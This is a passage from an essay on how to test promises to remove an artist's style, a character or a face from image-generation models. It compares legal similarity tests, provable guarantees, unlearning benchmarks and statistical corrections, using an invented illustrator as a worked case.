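But a combination can be frequent either because many people thought of it or because many copied one famous work. Darth Vader's helmet appears in a huge number of pictures online, and a model may draw it readily when asked for a villain in black armour. A score based on frequency alone would make the helmet look generic, although Lucasfilm's designers invented it. Anyone who used the method for a removal promise would first have to take the target's own works, and everything derived from them, out of the data used for the measurement. That might be feasible for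 an obscure illustrator but would be a huge job for *Star Wars*.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, object to comparing works in pairs at all, since a generator can produce an unlimited number of them. They compare whole collections. A neural network turns each work into a vector, and a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy measures how far apart the two groups of vectors are:

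MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are works from the first collection, y and y′ are works from the second, and k is a function that gives larger values for more similar vectors. The result is large if works resemble others in their own collection more than works in the other collection. To test whether a large result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the works between the collections many times and count how often a random split gives a value at least as large. They often detected a difference with only five to ten images from each source.

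This sensitivity is a problem for testing a removal. The method told AI-generated art from human art, which people in an earlier study did correctly only about 58 per cent of the time. It would therefore probably find that a model's pictures differ from McKernan's paintings even if the model had kept the style, because a machine made one of the collections. A model that copied a painting once in every hundred pictures could also pass as distinct. The method is more useful for checking near neighbours. A developer could compare the model's pictures for other artists before and after the removal, and a clear difference would suggest over-removal.

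### Proofs that leave similarity undefined

All of these programs estimate similarity and can be wrong about a particular picture. Some computer scientists want a mathematical guarantee instead, which requires a mathematical definition of "too similar."

Sarah Scheffler, Eran Tromer and Mayank Varia tried to define substantial similarity in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022). Their measure is description length, which is roughly the amount of new information someone must supply to produce a work. They compare how much a person would have to supply to produce the second work with access to the original and with access to only its unprotected elements. If access to the original greatly reduces that amount, the second work has taken a lot from it. This captures the purpose of filtration well, but someone still has to decide which elements are unprotected before making the calculation.

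The three later definitions assume similarity. In 2023 Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed near access-freeness, which compares the real model, p, with a "safe" model trained without access to a copyrighted work c. The real model meets the definition with parameter k if no output is more than 2^k times as likely from it as from the safe model, for any prompt. It follows that

p(outputs similar to c) ≤ 2^k × safe(outputs similar to c)

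If k is 10 and the safe model would produce something similar once in a billion attempts, the real model will do so at most about once in a million. The bound holds for any set of outputs that a judge might call similar, so the developer doesn't have to define that set.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a model can meet this definition and still let a user copy its training data word for word. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, and each answer may leak a little information, so a user who asks enough questions can combine the answers to recover the text. Cohen's counterexamples are artificial models built for the proof, and he accepts that the definition may still protect people in many ordinary settings.

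Near access-freeness has a more basic problem as a test of removal. In the Spiderman example, if the safe model has learned the character from photographs of people in costume, the real model may produce him just as often and still meet the definition. Cohen cites a similar legal objection, that it is no defence to copying that the copier could have copied the same work from somewhere else.

Cohen's own definition, first published in 2025, takes its name from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. A user counts as blameless if they would have at most a probability β of producing something too similar to a copyrighted work when using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. A training method is clean if every blameless user's risk of copying with the real model is at most κ. The definition also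 takes similarity as given, and Cohen calls it a feature that he never computes similarity.

He shows that differential privacy can provide this guarantee. Differential privacy is a way of training, usually with added random noise, that limits the influence of any single example, and a smaller ε means a tighter limit. The training data must also contain at most one item derived from each copyrighted work. The risk is then roughly

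κ ≈ e^ε × β × N

where N is the number of copyrighted works behind the data. For ε = 5 and N = 200,000, two values that Cohen uses, the factor in front of β is about 30 million. He conjectures that a careful person could get β down to one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the formula limits the risk to about 3 per cent. At one in a million, it gives a limit above 100 per cent, which is no limit at all. Cohen himself describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

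The condition on the data would be very hard to meet for a famous character, since a training set could include only one picture derived from Darth Vader. The definition also doesn't protect against people who set out to copy, such as someone who types "in the style of Kelly McKernan", and most removal promises are meant to address that kind of user.

In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues ask what someone could prove against a model in court. They describe two games. In the access game, the copyright owner tries to tell whether the developer trained the model on the owner's work, while keeping false accusations below an agreed rate. In the similarity game, the owner tries to reconstruct the work from the model. The developer guarantees a limit on how often even the best possible method would succeed.

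In experiments with Stable Diffusion and Llama 2, models trained with differential privacy resisted both kinds of attack much better than ordinary ones. A method designed for near access-freeness made little difference, even at stricter settings. Saha and colleagues also point out that their kind of guarantee is one that owners can check. If a developer claims that nobody can reconstruct a painting more than 1 per cent of the time, the painter can refute the claim by finding a method that does better. Such a guarantee would be useful in a removal contract because the artist would not have to rely only on the developer's own tests.

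But the framework doesn't define similarity either. Users have to choose a distance function and a threshold. For pictures, the researchers chose CLIP and DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. The guarantee can be no better than the distance function, and Ahn and colleagues found that CLIP largely misses brushwork.

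## The case against using legal similarity as the test

Bogen and colleagues, who include computer scientists and copyright scholars, argue that no notion of similarity would let a program decide, across all works, which outputs are substantially similar to which originals under copyright law. Their reasons have more to do with how copyright works than with the weaknesses of any particular program, so if they are right, a better distance function would not help much.

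### Why one formula doesn't fit every work

The main objection to this test is that the same feature can matter in one work and not in another. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a colour scheme, which may be a problem for a model to copy from one picture but not from another. In an abstract painting of three coloured bands, the colours may be most of what the painter contributed, while in a photograph of a sunset they come mainly from the sky. A program that gives colour the same weight in both cases will get at least one of them wrong. If the weights vary, somebody has to set them for each work, which takes most of the judgement that the program was supposed to replace.

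This applies even to different pictures of one character. A technique that stops a model from imitating one image of Mickey Mouse may not stop it from imitating another, and may be no use for other Disney characters. Mickey is also a difficult case because the 1928 version has been in the US public domain since 2024, but features that Disney added in later decades are still protected. A program would need to identify which version each feature came from.

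The argument is strong against a fixed rule such as a CLIP threshold, but weaker against a program that works from a written list of features for one target, such as Darth Vader's helmet, mask and cape. A promise about Vader doesn't require a test that also works for Mickey Mouse. But someone still has to write each list, which is manageable for a studio with twenty characters and much less so for a developer that has made promises to thousands of illustrators. Bogen and colleagues rely on the fact that courts have never reduced the test to a formula, which doesn't prove that a program could never match a judge. Judges also disagree with each other, as they did about the photographs of Michael Jordan.

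Fair use is harder to work around. The function φ_c, which Farashah and colleagues use to mark whether an output exhibits a concept, takes only the output as input. A legal version would also need at least the earlier work and what someone does with the output. None of the removal methods that Bogen and colleagues describe can distinguish a parody from a picture that competes with the original, because the system usually has no information about the user's purpose. A court is unlikely to hold someone liable for generating a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeping it private, but it might if they sold the same picture on T-shirts. The parties can extend the promise to every similar output, whatever its use, as they can for a face or voice, but then it also forbids parodies that copyright law allows.

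### Too narrow and too broad at once

Under-removal leaves some of the target behind. A badly drawn boundary produces under-removal and over-removal at the same time. A rule meant to remove Spider-Man by blocking muscular figures in red and blue suits would also block Superman, but would let through Spider-Man in his black suit.

Bogen and colleagues see this as a general problem with concepts like "Spiderman", which have no clear boundaries. Suppression broad enough to block him reliably would probably also block parodies and other superheroes with similar colours. A developer might also have to suppress non-infringing cartoon mice to stop a model from drawing one too similar to Mickey Mouse.

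Removing training data can fail to stop a model from producing the target, even when the developer is careful about licences. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work on stated conditions. The training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs from Disney World, where staff dress up as him. A photographer's licence for such a picture doesn't cover Disney's rights in the character. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model produced a figure that a court could find substantially similar to Disney's character.

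Bogen and colleagues print one such picture but don't report how often the model produces them, so the example shows only that this can happen. That possibility is enough to confirm the problem with retraining as a gold standard, because a developer's model could match CommonCanvas perfectly and still generate Mickey Mouse.

The example also weakens a possible defence. A developer accused of copying could retrain its model without the plaintiff's work and show that similar pictures still appear. Bogen and colleagues argue that this wouldn't rule out the work as the cause, because copies and adaptations of it may remain elsewhere in the data, just as Mickey remained in the holiday photographs. They are also wary of plaintiffs using a change in the retrained model's behaviour as evidence of copying, since two training runs on the same data can differ too.

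A developer can instead put a filter around the model, but the filter has to recognise Mickey Mouse to block him. An artist who wants a company to stop holding their work in any form won't be satisfied with a filter that depends on that work. And a developer that publishes its model's parameters can't make users run a filter, so any suppression has to be in the parameters themselves.

### One picture in court, a million on the server

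Scharrenberg and Sun point out that courts rule after the fact, while developers have to act in advance. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a related difference in working methods. Lawyers decide many questions on the facts and context of each case, whereas machine-learning researchers choose a metric in advance and apply it to every case. The metric may leave out a fact that would have changed the legal decision.

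The difference in scale also changes how much errors matter. Suppose a program gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, both for pictures that cross the legal line and for pictures that don't. That would be impressive in a courtroom, where the owner has already picked out a suspicious picture. Now suppose a service produces a million pictures, of which 1,000 cross the line. The program catches 950 of them but also flags 49,950 that don't cross it, so about 98 per cent of the pictures it blocks are blocked by mistake. It also isn't much use for measuring the model's failure rate, because it flags 5.09 per cent of these pictures and would flag 5 per cent if none of them crossed the line.

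The same problem would arise with any assessor that had that error rate, whether or not it applied the law. A developer can reduce the problem by measuring the error rate carefully and having people check the flagged pictures. But the developer can't measure the error rate of a legal test, because no court has ruled on a random sample of a model's outputs. Copyright lawyers could label some outputs, but the developer would then be measuring how often the test agrees with those lawyers.

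### Promising effort instead of a result

Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts to remove specific works from its data and suppress related outputs, including after someone reported a failure. Under this standard, a developer that made those efforts shouldn't face a massive fine because its model still occasionally produces something similar. Bogen and colleagues also warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X", since the ability to generalise that makes these models useful also lets them produce X in other ways.

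Other areas of law already work like this. Cooper and colleagues cite trade secrets, where the owner must make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, a standard that has risen as security has improved. In cybersecurity, the US Federal Trade Commission has argued that a company acts unfairly if it neglects cheap, widely used protections, and more is expected of large companies than of small ones.

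A best-efforts clause is a much weaker promise to a painter. The developer could do everything a careful company would do and still sell pictures in the painter's style, and the painter would have no grounds for complaint. Similarity would also still have to be measured, because deciding which removal methods a reasonable developer should use requires knowing which ones work, and that depends on which outputs still count as the target. The clause would be more useful if it listed the methods to use, the tests to run after each update, and the deadline for fixing a reported failure.

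Critics of legal tests can also ask developers to use technical tests, disclose them in full and make no claims about infringement. A developer might report, for example, that a named program found Mickey Mouse in 0.6 per cent of outputs from 10,000 listed prompts. Anyone with access to the model can check such a statement without a legal opinion. Some of the infrastructure for this exists. *eval-unlearn* (2026) provides nine standard measures and a public leaderboard that records the settings used for each result, so others can reproduce it. Researchers have sometimes recovered content that others believed had been removed from a model, so any such report should be dated and open to revision.

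### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

The figure for Mickey Mouse comes from *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022. The targets were ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of offensive content. The researchers trained a separate model for each celebrity, style and character.

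The removal test uses about 10,000 prompts per target, which a language model wrote by listing aspects of a scene, such as setting, clothing and action, and combining them. One prompt is for Pikachu, the yellow Pokémon character, in a medieval knight's armour. This is much better than testing with ten or twenty prompts, although nearly all the printed examples name the target. A face-recognition program checks the pictures for celebrities. For styles and characters, a vision-language model compares the edited model's picture with three that the original model made from the same prompt, and decides whether it shows the same target.

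The benchmark tests near neighbours using the 100 words from WordNet, a large database of English words, that CLIP places closest to the target. For each word, it prompts each edited model for ten photographs and counts how many show the right thing. It also covers image quality, prompts in five other languages, whether the model still depicts the rest of a prompt when the target is missing, resistance to deliberate attempts to bring the target back, and the computing resources each method needs.

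| Method | Style still present (%) | Neighbours of style drawn correctly (%) | Character still present (%) | Neighbours of character drawn correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 63.8 | 69.8 | 68.3 | 57.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 21.3 | 56.3 | 34.9 | 52.5 |
| Ablating Concepts | 41.3 | 67.6 | 33.0 | 55.2 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 9.8 | 38.4 | 4.7 | 32.9 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 36.3 | 69.6 | 3.4 | 50.3 |
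| Selective Amnesia | 19.9 | 12.7 | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Receler | 3.8 | 33.7 | 2.6 | 37.1 |
| MACE | 19.6 | 46.9 | 5.0 | 38.3 |

Unified Concept Editing did well on characters, cutting their presence to 3.4 per cent while keeping most of the neighbouring concepts. No method did well on styles; the two that cut a style's presence below 10 per cent also lost about half of the neighbours that the original model could draw, and those that kept nearly all the neighbours left the style in more than a third of the pictures. Celebrities were the easiest to remove, and every method cut their presence below 10 per cent.

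Moon and colleagues also rank the methods on each measure and average the ranks. Unified Concept Editing has the best average, although it ranks sixth out of seven at removing the target. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise that it uses the benchmark's top-ranked method and still break most promises about style.

In the researchers' most striking example of over-removal, removing Pikachu also made the model worse at drawing bananas. The original model drew a banana in eight pictures out of ten, compared with one after removal with Receler and two with Erased Stable Diffusion. MACE produced some bananas in the wrong colour, as if it had removed yellow along with the character. Each figure comes from only ten pictures, and the researchers picked the words to illustrate the problem, but the drop from eight to one is unlikely to be chance.

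The style figures need more caution. In a check on pictures with known labels, the vision-language model recognised 82.5 per cent of the styles that were present and raised a false alarm on 4.7 per cent of the rest. Receler's 3.8 per cent is below that false-alarm rate, so the styles may have disappeared entirely. The check also used broad movements such as Impressionism and Surrealism, and nobody knows the error rate for harder distinctions, such as telling Monet from Renoir. Moon and colleagues accept that the absolute scores may be imperfect but think they still show which methods do better than others. A ranking is enough for choosing a method, but a promise to stay within a 5 per cent limit depends on the absolute score.

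### SELECT and its sibling concepts

Moon and colleagues measure damage to neighbours after a removal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, try to prevent that damage by choosing the boundary before the removal. Concept erasure usually trains the edited model to respond to the target's name as the original model responds to another prompt, called the anchor. Developers often use an empty prompt or a general one such as "art".

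The choice of anchor matters a lot. In tests on ten targets, an anchor that overlapped heavily with the target left too much of it behind. A completely unrelated anchor removed the target more thoroughly but did the most damage to everything else. The best compromise was what Zhang and colleagues call a sibling exclusive concept, which belongs to the same category as the target but lacks its defining features. For a corgi, this could be another breed of dog.

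SELECT finds the siblings in four steps:

1. A language model proposes candidates.
2. A second language model estimates how strongly words associated with the target also go with each candidate. SELECT keeps the candidates with the least overlap.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into prompts in place of the target and checks how natural the sentence sounds. The most natural one becomes the anchor.
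4. The best of the others go on a list of concepts that the edit must leave alone.

The researchers tested SELECT on nine targets, including Spider-Man, using an existing removal method called SPEED. With a general anchor such as "sky", CLIP still identified the target in 35.6 per cent of pictures on average. With SELECT, that fell to 0.5 per cent, and the share of neighbours CLIP identified correctly rose from 91.6 to 92.5 per cent. CLIP's identification rate for Spider-Man fell from 18.5 per cent to zero.

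CLIP was only choosing the best label from a list of fewer than twenty, so this result is a weaker answer to Bogen and colleagues' favourite example than it looks. An image of a masked man in a webbed suit would count as a successful removal if another label on the list scored slightly higher. A language model also proposed the neighbours for the test, so some of them may have been concepts that SELECT was instructed to protect.

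The results for people and styles are less impressive. When the researchers removed 100 celebrities with SPEED, SELECT cut the share that a detector still recognised from 24.2 to 12.7 per cent. For 100 artists' styles, it lowered the average CLIP score from 26.93 to 25.70, but the score for the artists to be kept also fell, from 28.63 to 27.80. Zhang and colleagues offer a possible reason why styles are harder. When they swapped parts of an edited model into the original model, one at a time, a few parts accounted for most of the effect of removing a celebrity, while the effect of removing a style was spread across more parts.

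These larger tests also had to leave out the protected siblings, because one artist's sibling may be another artist whose style the developer has promised to remove, and the same name could then be on both the list to remove and the list to keep. The tests used a fixed list of 100 names to keep instead. For faces and styles, the experiments therefore tested SELECT's choice of anchor but not its boundary. A developer who has promised many removals would face the same conflict between the lists.

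### Technical tests have boundaries too

The best reply to the critics is that their alternative, a technical test, also requires someone to decide which outputs count as the target and which as neighbours. If no outside standard guides that choice, the developer makes it alone.

In the benchmark by Moon and colleagues, the instructions to a vision-language model largely determine what counts as a match. They tell it to answer "yes" only if the picture matches most features of the target, and "I don't know" if the resemblance is only partial. An artist might reasonably think that a partial resemblance breaks the promise to remove their style. The reference pictures also come from the original image model, not from the artist, so the standard for "Van Gogh" is what Stable Diffusion produced from his name before the removal. In one example in the paper, the target is Édouard Manet's style,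 but the prompt asks for Manet himself at a café. The vision-language model's reasons for answering "yes" include the man's beard, white shirt and seated pose as well as the brushwork.

*Evaluating and Enhancing Generative Model Unlearning with LLM World Knowledge* (Mahan, Yeats et al., 2026) uses a language model to draw more of the boundary. Its tool prompts the model to list a target's siblings and attributes, then identify which attributes are unique to the target. For *Star Wars*, the model classed lightsabers and Darth Vader as unique and robots and spaceships as common, which is roughly what a copyright lawyer would do. One of the tool's questions is whether the target exclusively owns the attribute financially. For Mickey Mouse, however, the model listed ears, gloves and other parts and classed none of them as unique. Copyright law protects the combination of those parts, which a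 test of each part separately can't detect.

Disclosure helps because outsiders can read the instructions and object to them. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to accept the boundary, and a developer free to choose among tests can publish the one it passes. In the PSALM experiment, for example, word matching gave a perfect result for the stories, while PSALM still found some of the outputs very similar to the originals. The law at least gives the artist a standard that the developer didn't write. Even if no program can apply that standard, the parties can use it to decide which features to check for, and people or software can then do the checking without anyone claiming to decide infringement.

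Minnie Mouse shows why the source of the boundary matters. In Moon and colleagues' tests, four methods got Mickey below 10 per cent, but with each of them the model failed to draw Minnie in ten out of ten pictures. The benchmark counts this as damage, just like the missing bananas. Copyright law would treat the two losses differently, because Disney still owns rights in most versions of Minnie, while a banana's colour is not protected.

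## Where the standards disagree about the same outputs

Minnie Mouse is one case in which a benchmark and copyright law lead to different verdicts. An invented case allows a comparison of more standards on more pictures. Ilse Marrow is an illustrator who doesn't exist. She has published about 300 paintings of ferries, night markets and kitchens, with long narrow faces, light from below, violet outlines, patterned shadows and tilted tables. She is in her fifties, with cropped grey hair and heavy round glasses. A developer, also invented, says that it has removed her style and her face from its image model. Users then get these six pictures from it:

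1. A near-copy. It repeats the composition of Marrow's *The Ferry Cook*, in which a woman ladles soup on deck, but in daylight instead of at night.
2. A new subject in the same style. Two astronauts repair a satellite, with every feature of Marrow's style except the tilted tables. Marrow has never painted space.
3. A genre convention. A fox carries a lantern through falling snow, as in many picture books. Marrow has painted one too.
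4. A parody. In the composition of *The Ferry Cook*, a robot ladles out hundreds of identical Marrow prints.
5. A look-alike. A user who resembles Marrow uploads her own photograph and gets a realistic portrait of herself.
6. A caricature. Marrow has an enormous head and glasses the size of dinner plates, in plain pen and ink.

The verdicts in the table are predictions. "Breaks" means the picture counts against the developer's promise. The relevant law is copyright for the first four pictures and the right of publicity for the last two.

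| Picture | The law | People who know the work or the face | Strangers | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | Breaks. It repeats Marrow's own arrangement. | Breaks. They recognise the painting. | Breaks. The two pictures match side by side. | Breaks. One of the 300 paintings is a very close match. |
| New subject | Probably keeps. It follows no particular painting, and only Sobel's reading leaves a risk. | Breaks. Four of the five features are there. | Breaks, if they have seen several of her paintings. | Unclear. Another illustrator's work may score closer. |
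| Genre convention | Keeps. Anyone may paint a fox with a lantern. | Keeps. They know older examples. | May break. It looks like the one Marrow fox they have seen. | May break. The subject and colours raise the score. |
| Parody | Probably keeps. It is similar enough to infringe, but fair use may excuse it. | Breaks. The style is hers. | Breaks, for the same reason. | Breaks. The score takes no account of the joke. |
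| Look-alike | Keeps, unless someone passes it off as Marrow. | Breaks. Many of her friends name her. | Unpredictable. They might not match two real photographs of her. | Probably breaks, if the two faces are close enough. |
| Caricature | Probably keeps. The exaggeration transforms her likeness. | Breaks. They name her at once. | May break. They match the hair and glasses. | Probably keeps. The proportions no longer fit her photographs. |

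One picture in six clearly breaks the promise under the law alone, but people who know Marrow's work or face judge that five in six do.

### One painting or a whole career

The standards in the table disagree about the astronauts because copyright law requires comparing them with one painting at a time, while an illustrator compares them with everything Marrow has painted. Software can make either comparison. Yin and colleagues require the copyright owner to name the reference image, reasoning that owners usually start from a suspicious output and already know which work it resembles. That requirement suits the near-copy, but Marrow would have no painting to name for the astronauts.

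Comparing whole collections doesn't solve the problem, because a developer could pass such a test without removing the style. Mukherjee and Chang compared 200 of Monet's water lily paintings with 200 pictures from each of five image models, all prompted for water lilies in Monet's style. By their measure, the distance from Monet's collection was 0.18 for the oldest model and 0.50 or more for the two newest. All five models differed from Monet by far more than chance would explain, although nobody had removed his style from any of them.

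The same researchers also searched for copies of single works. For each human painting, they found the most similar other human painting in the same broad style. They then flagged an AI picture only if it was closer to a human painting than 99 per cent of those pairs were to each other. Among 2,500 pictures from the oldest model, CLIP flagged none, LPIPS flagged six, and SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure, flagged one other. All seven were false alarms, with subjects quite unlike those of the paintings they supposedly copied. This way of setting a threshold is still worth borrowing, because it allows a model as much resemblance as artists working in the same style ordinarily show. But it would not flag the astronaut pictures, so a promise about style needs a separate test for pictures that imitate a style without copying any single work.

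### Whose eye counts

Strangers may connect the fox with Marrow because they have seen only one other fox with a lantern, whereas illustrators have seen dozens. That seems to be a reason to prefer expert judges. Marrow knows her own work best, but artists can be surprisingly reluctant to recognise themselves in an imitation. In *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) asked twelve living artists for three works each and had ChatGPT make two new pictures in the spirit of each work. The artists then rated how far they recognised their own visual language in the new pictures. Their ratings averaged 3.58 out of 10 but varied widely. If Marrow reacted as most of them did, making her the sole judge would help the developer.

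Dinu and colleagues also used five vision networks to compare the 72 imitations with the originals. The correlation between any two networks' distances was only 0.54 to 0.60, where 1 would mean the distances rose and fell exactly together. An imitation that is close to its original by one network's measure may therefore be much further away by another's. The imitations matched the originals best in texture and colour and much less well in composition, but the prompt had asked ChatGPT for a different composition. The researchers also suggest that one network's results agree with the artists' ratings, because its average distance was 0.648 and the artists' average rating converts to 0.642. Those averages are on unrelated scales, so their closeness doesn't show that the network's distances matched the artists' ratings for any particular picture.

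Software doesn't match lay judgments of style well either. *StyleJudge* (Lokesh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected 728 ratings of photographs that a model had converted to ten broad styles, such as mosaic and Impressionism. The correlation with these ratings was 0.04 for a standard texture measure, 0.17 for CLIP and −0.40 for LPIPS. The LPIPS result was so low partly because the researchers gave higher scores to pictures that stayed closer to the original photograph, so strong stylisation lowered the score. Their own program, which is given two examples of the style before it rates a picture, reached 0.29. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the raters, who were three project members without art training. Only one of them rated each pair, and in a pilot study two raters hardly agreed with each other.

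*World Editing* (2026) concerns a different task, judging whether new textures match a video game's art style. It compares the majority view of human judges with CSD, a network trained to recognise artists' styles. CSD scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### What the picture doesn't show

The legal result differs from the judgment of people who know Marrow for the parody, the look-alike and the caricature, mainly because legal judgments depend on facts outside the picture. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court accepted that a parody has to borrow from its target to make its point. Whether fair use excuses the robot cook depends partly on whether it mocks Marrow's painting or only uses it to attract attention. Scharrenberg and Sun attribute their program's trouble with pastiche partly to the law itself, since human experts also disagree about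 where imitation becomes lawful pastiche. A better model wouldn't remove that disagreement, so the parties have to ask a simpler question, such as whether most of the panel thinks the picture makes fun of Marrow's work.

The look-alike is harder for a panel to judge but easier for the developer, which has the photograph the user uploaded, so an exception for look-alikes can depend on the request. A panel can apply an exception for caricature without knowing who asked for the picture, because the exaggeration is visible in it. If someone later sells the look-alike's portrait as a picture of Marrow, Marrow may have a claim against the seller, as Jacqueline Onassis had against Dior, but no test of the model could have predicted that.

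### No failures in a thousand

One near-copy is enough for a lawsuit, while one vaguely Marrow-like astronaut in ten thousand pictures would bother few people. It makes sense to set different limits for the two, but a test can only ever show that a rate is low. If a share p of outputs fails, the chance that 1,000 independent outputs all pass is

(1 − p)^1000

If 1,000 outputs all pass, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 outputs is about 5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives nearly the same limit.

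The bound holds only for the kind of prompts in the sample. If all 1,000 prompts contained the words "Ilse Marrow", the bound doesn't cover requests for violet-outlined ferries that leave out the name. The outputs must also be independent. Suppose the developer made 20 pictures from each of 50 prompts, and each prompt either always brings the style back or never does. The test then amounts to 50 trials, and the bound rises to about 6 per cent.

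### Correcting for the assessor's mistakes

Suppose the assessor is a program that detects 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean pictures. It flags 80 of 1,000 outputs, or 8 per cent. The flags come from two sources:

flagged share = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 3.5 per cent

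About 35 of the 1,000 pictures are real failures, and only about 40 per cent of the program's flags are right. If the contract allows a 5 per cent failure rate, the corrected figure is within the limit, although the raw figure exceeds it.

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3 to 2.4 per cent. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the corrected estimate, mainly because the false-positive rate came from a study with only 32 uninfected people.

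The same difficulty affects a removal test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to AI judges and give a formula for the margin of error. If the developer measured the program's error rates on 200 failures and 200 clean pictures labelled by people, the 95 per cent interval around the 3.5 per cent would run from 0 to about 7 per cent. Testing more outputs would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. With labels for 2,000 clean pictures, the interval would run from about 1.4 to 6 per cent. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a few examples of each kind first, then allocating the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most.

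Lee and colleagues also show that error rates measured on one set of outputs remain valid for another, provided the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the output is right or wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when the mistakes also depend on something else. One AI judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. Its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the correct result.

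This mistake is easy to make when testing removal, because pictures in Marrow's style are easiest to get from the original model. The style is obvious in those pictures, but the edited model's failures may show only traces of it. If the program detects 90 per cent of the obvious cases and 60 per cent of the faint ones, the same 8 per cent flag rate implies a true rate of 0.03 / 0.55, or about 5.5 per cent, so the developer has missed its 5 per cent limit after all. The labelled failures should therefore come from the edited model, even though they are harder to collect.

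### Subtracting a control face

For the face, suppose people who know Marrow name her for 30 per cent of the pictures made from prompts about her, and for 12 per cent of the pictures of a control face, another woman with grey hair and round glasses. Subtracting the control rate, as in a trademark survey, leaves 18 points. The margin of error is about 11 points either way with 100 pictures of each, and between 5 and 6 with 400 of each.

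Because the 12 per cent is a false-alarm rate, the 18-point difference is only the numerator in the formula for the share of pictures that show Marrow's face. If Marrow's friends would recognise 90 per cent of true likenesses, the share is 0.18 / (0.90 − 0.12), or about 23 per cent. A criterion can use either the difference or the share but must specify which. If a program replaces the friends, it may make different mistakes on the two sets of pictures, and Edwards and colleagues advise correcting each set's recognition rate with the program's error rates on that set before subtracting.

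The choice of control matters more than any of this. If the control looked so much like Marrow that her friends named her in 25 per cent of the control pictures, the gap would shrink to 5 points without any change in the model. The parties therefore need to choose the control before anyone sees the results.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold for a program's score catches more works in Marrow's style and more by artists with similar styles. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) measured how badly CSD separates such artists, using 1,799 paintings and prints by 91 artists. For 23 of them, the artist's works were typically closer to another artist's works than to each other. Raphael's pictures were closer to Mantegna's, for example, and Delacroix's to Goya's. The samples were too small to be sure about most of these artists individually, but the number of such artists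 stayed between 16 and 28 when Frochte resampled the pictures.

Frochte then trained an image model to imitate Frederic Leighton, a Victorian painter. CSD rated all 57 of its pictures as closer to John William Godward, who painted in a similar tradition, than to Leighton. A developer using this comparison to test whether a style had been removed could have reported that Leighton's style was absent from a model trained to produce it. Nobody asked people whether the pictures looked like Leighton's, so the training may have failed too. An adjustment that lowers the scores of artists who score as similar to everybody helped with some pairs of artists but fixed only 3 of the 57 results.

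The next table shows how changing the threshold affects the results when CSD compares two pictures at a time. The figures are rough estimates calculated from Frochte's results, assuming that scores for same-artist and different-artist pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. This assumption reproduces the error rate of about 20 per cent that Frochte reports for randomly chosen artists.

| Same-artist pairs missed | Pairs by randomly chosen artists wrongly matched | Pairs by the most similar artists wrongly matched |
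|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 82% |
| 20% | 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 5% | 23% |

A filter that blocked every picture above the strictest of these thresholds would catch nearly all pictures in Marrow's style, but also about four in five in the style of her closest neighbour. Comparing each output with many of Marrow's paintings would improve these figures, but the trade-off would remain. Testing only against unrelated pictures can hide it. *Measuring Similarity between Artistic and AI Generated Images using Siamese Neural Networks* (Castro Elvira, Pineda Rugerio and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.4 per cent accuracy at telling whether an AI picture derives from a given artwork. The test compared derived pictures with random ones that had no connection to the artwork, so it doesn't show how well the method would separate similar pictures, such as the foxes with lanterns.

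A developer can also fix the false-alarm rate in advance and accept the resulting detection rate. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does this for antibody tests, then applies the usual correction, assuming the test achieves the target rate. For Marrow, the clean pictures used to set the threshold should be by the artists whose styles are closest to hers, since their pictures are the ones at risk of being falsely flagged.

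### A written criterion for each target

The two criteria below fill in all seven parts for Marrow. The numbers are examples, and the parties would negotiate the actual values. Sixteen failures in 500 is the most that still gives 95 per cent confidence in a failure rate below 5 per cent. The style criterion also checks that the model still draws what the user asked for, much as Zhang and colleagues score style and content against separate descriptions.

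| Part | Marrow's style | Marrow's face |
|---|---|---|
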